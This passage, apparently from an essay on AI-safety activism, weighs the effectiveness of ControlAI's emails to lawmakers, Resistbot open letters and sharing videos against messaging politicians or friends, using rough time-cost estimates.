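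*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* estimates that over 10,000 emails from the group's British subscribers persuaded 5 to 10 parliamentarians to sign its campaign statement, or about one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. More than 110 British lawmakers supported the campaign, so most were not won over by email. About half of the lawmakers ControlAI's staff briefed went on to support it, a much higher success rate than email had.

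Emails may still have helped in ways that this estimate misses, for example by making a lawmaker more willing to accept a briefing.

A direct request seems to matter a great deal, judging by the Siliconversations video, which was made solely to get viewers to write. Coxon's thread reached a far larger audience, and some people who saw the news acted at once. On 10 September 2026, two people started open letters on Resistbot, which sends letters to American politicians. *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, which had 233 signers at one count, cites Coxon's post and puts its views at over 70 million. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, whose writer was "horrified to read today" about the warnings from Anthropic's researchers, had 645 signers.

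Those 878 signatures don't measure how many people responded to the thread, which had 70 million views. Some viewers may have signed different letters, phoned their representatives or joined a group, and some of the signers may never have seen Coxon's post.

These records have a larger gap for anyone interested in slacktivism. They count people who saw a video, joined a mailing list or signed a letter, but don't separate those who had shared something from those who hadn't. ControlAI could fill this gap by asking a randomly chosen half of its new subscribers to share a video, then asking all of them a week later to write to their representatives. If the people asked to share were less likely to write than the others, sharing would be replacing more demanding help, and if they were more likely to write, it would be leading to it.

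### What else the same minutes could do

Reposting takes a few seconds, while reading an article properly and writing a couple of sentences about it might take ten minutes. *Make your voice heard on AI Safety*, a tool for contacting German and EU representatives, says sending a pre-written message through ControlAI takes three minutes.

On a rough calculation, messaging a politician looks better than sharing a video. Suppose the woman in the earlier examples posts the Siliconversations video and 60 friends see it. In the Facebook records from 2014 and 2015, people clicked on about 6.5% of the links they saw, so about four friends would watch. If one viewer in 40 then sends an email, as the video's totals suggest, she would generate about one email for every ten posts, whereas she could send one herself in three minutes.

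Her email still has limited influence. If it takes 1,000 to 2,000 emails to win one parliamentarian's support, and each takes three minutes, the total is 50 to 100 hours of constituents' time. She also can't keep sending the same email with the same effect, so a phone call may be a better next step. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* provides a script, with material from ControlAI, for asking a member of Congress to back a bill that would require AI companies to be able to shut down their models.

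She could also message friends privately. If half of them open the link, as in the earlier comparison, she would need to send eight messages to match the post's four viewers, which would take 16 minutes at two minutes each. The post looks like the better use of time if only the number of viewers matters, but she can send the messages to people who have never thought about AI risk.

The figure of one half is a guess, though. No study appears to have compared a friend's public post about AI risk with a friend's private message, measuring how long each takes and what the recipients do afterwards. Such a study would need to include friends who never reply, because the sender is most likely to remember the good conversations.

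Sharing can also affect a person's credibility, which is harder to measure than the time she spends. If she shares an alarming article without opening it, as people often do, and a friend points out that the headline is wrong, her friends may take her next warning less seriously. Private messages can reduce goodwill too, especially if she keeps sending them to someone who isn't interested. But a careful post can improve her reputation if it tells friends something useful or turns out to be right. Researchers have counted the people who mute or unfollow a frequent poster, but those counts don't show how much less the remaining friends trust her.

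Anyone who worries that posting will replace harder work can do the harder work first. Someone who emails her representative before posting about it can't use the post as an excuse to skip the email. She can also tell her friends how long the email took and give them the link, so that her post includes a specific action to take, which many warnings lack.
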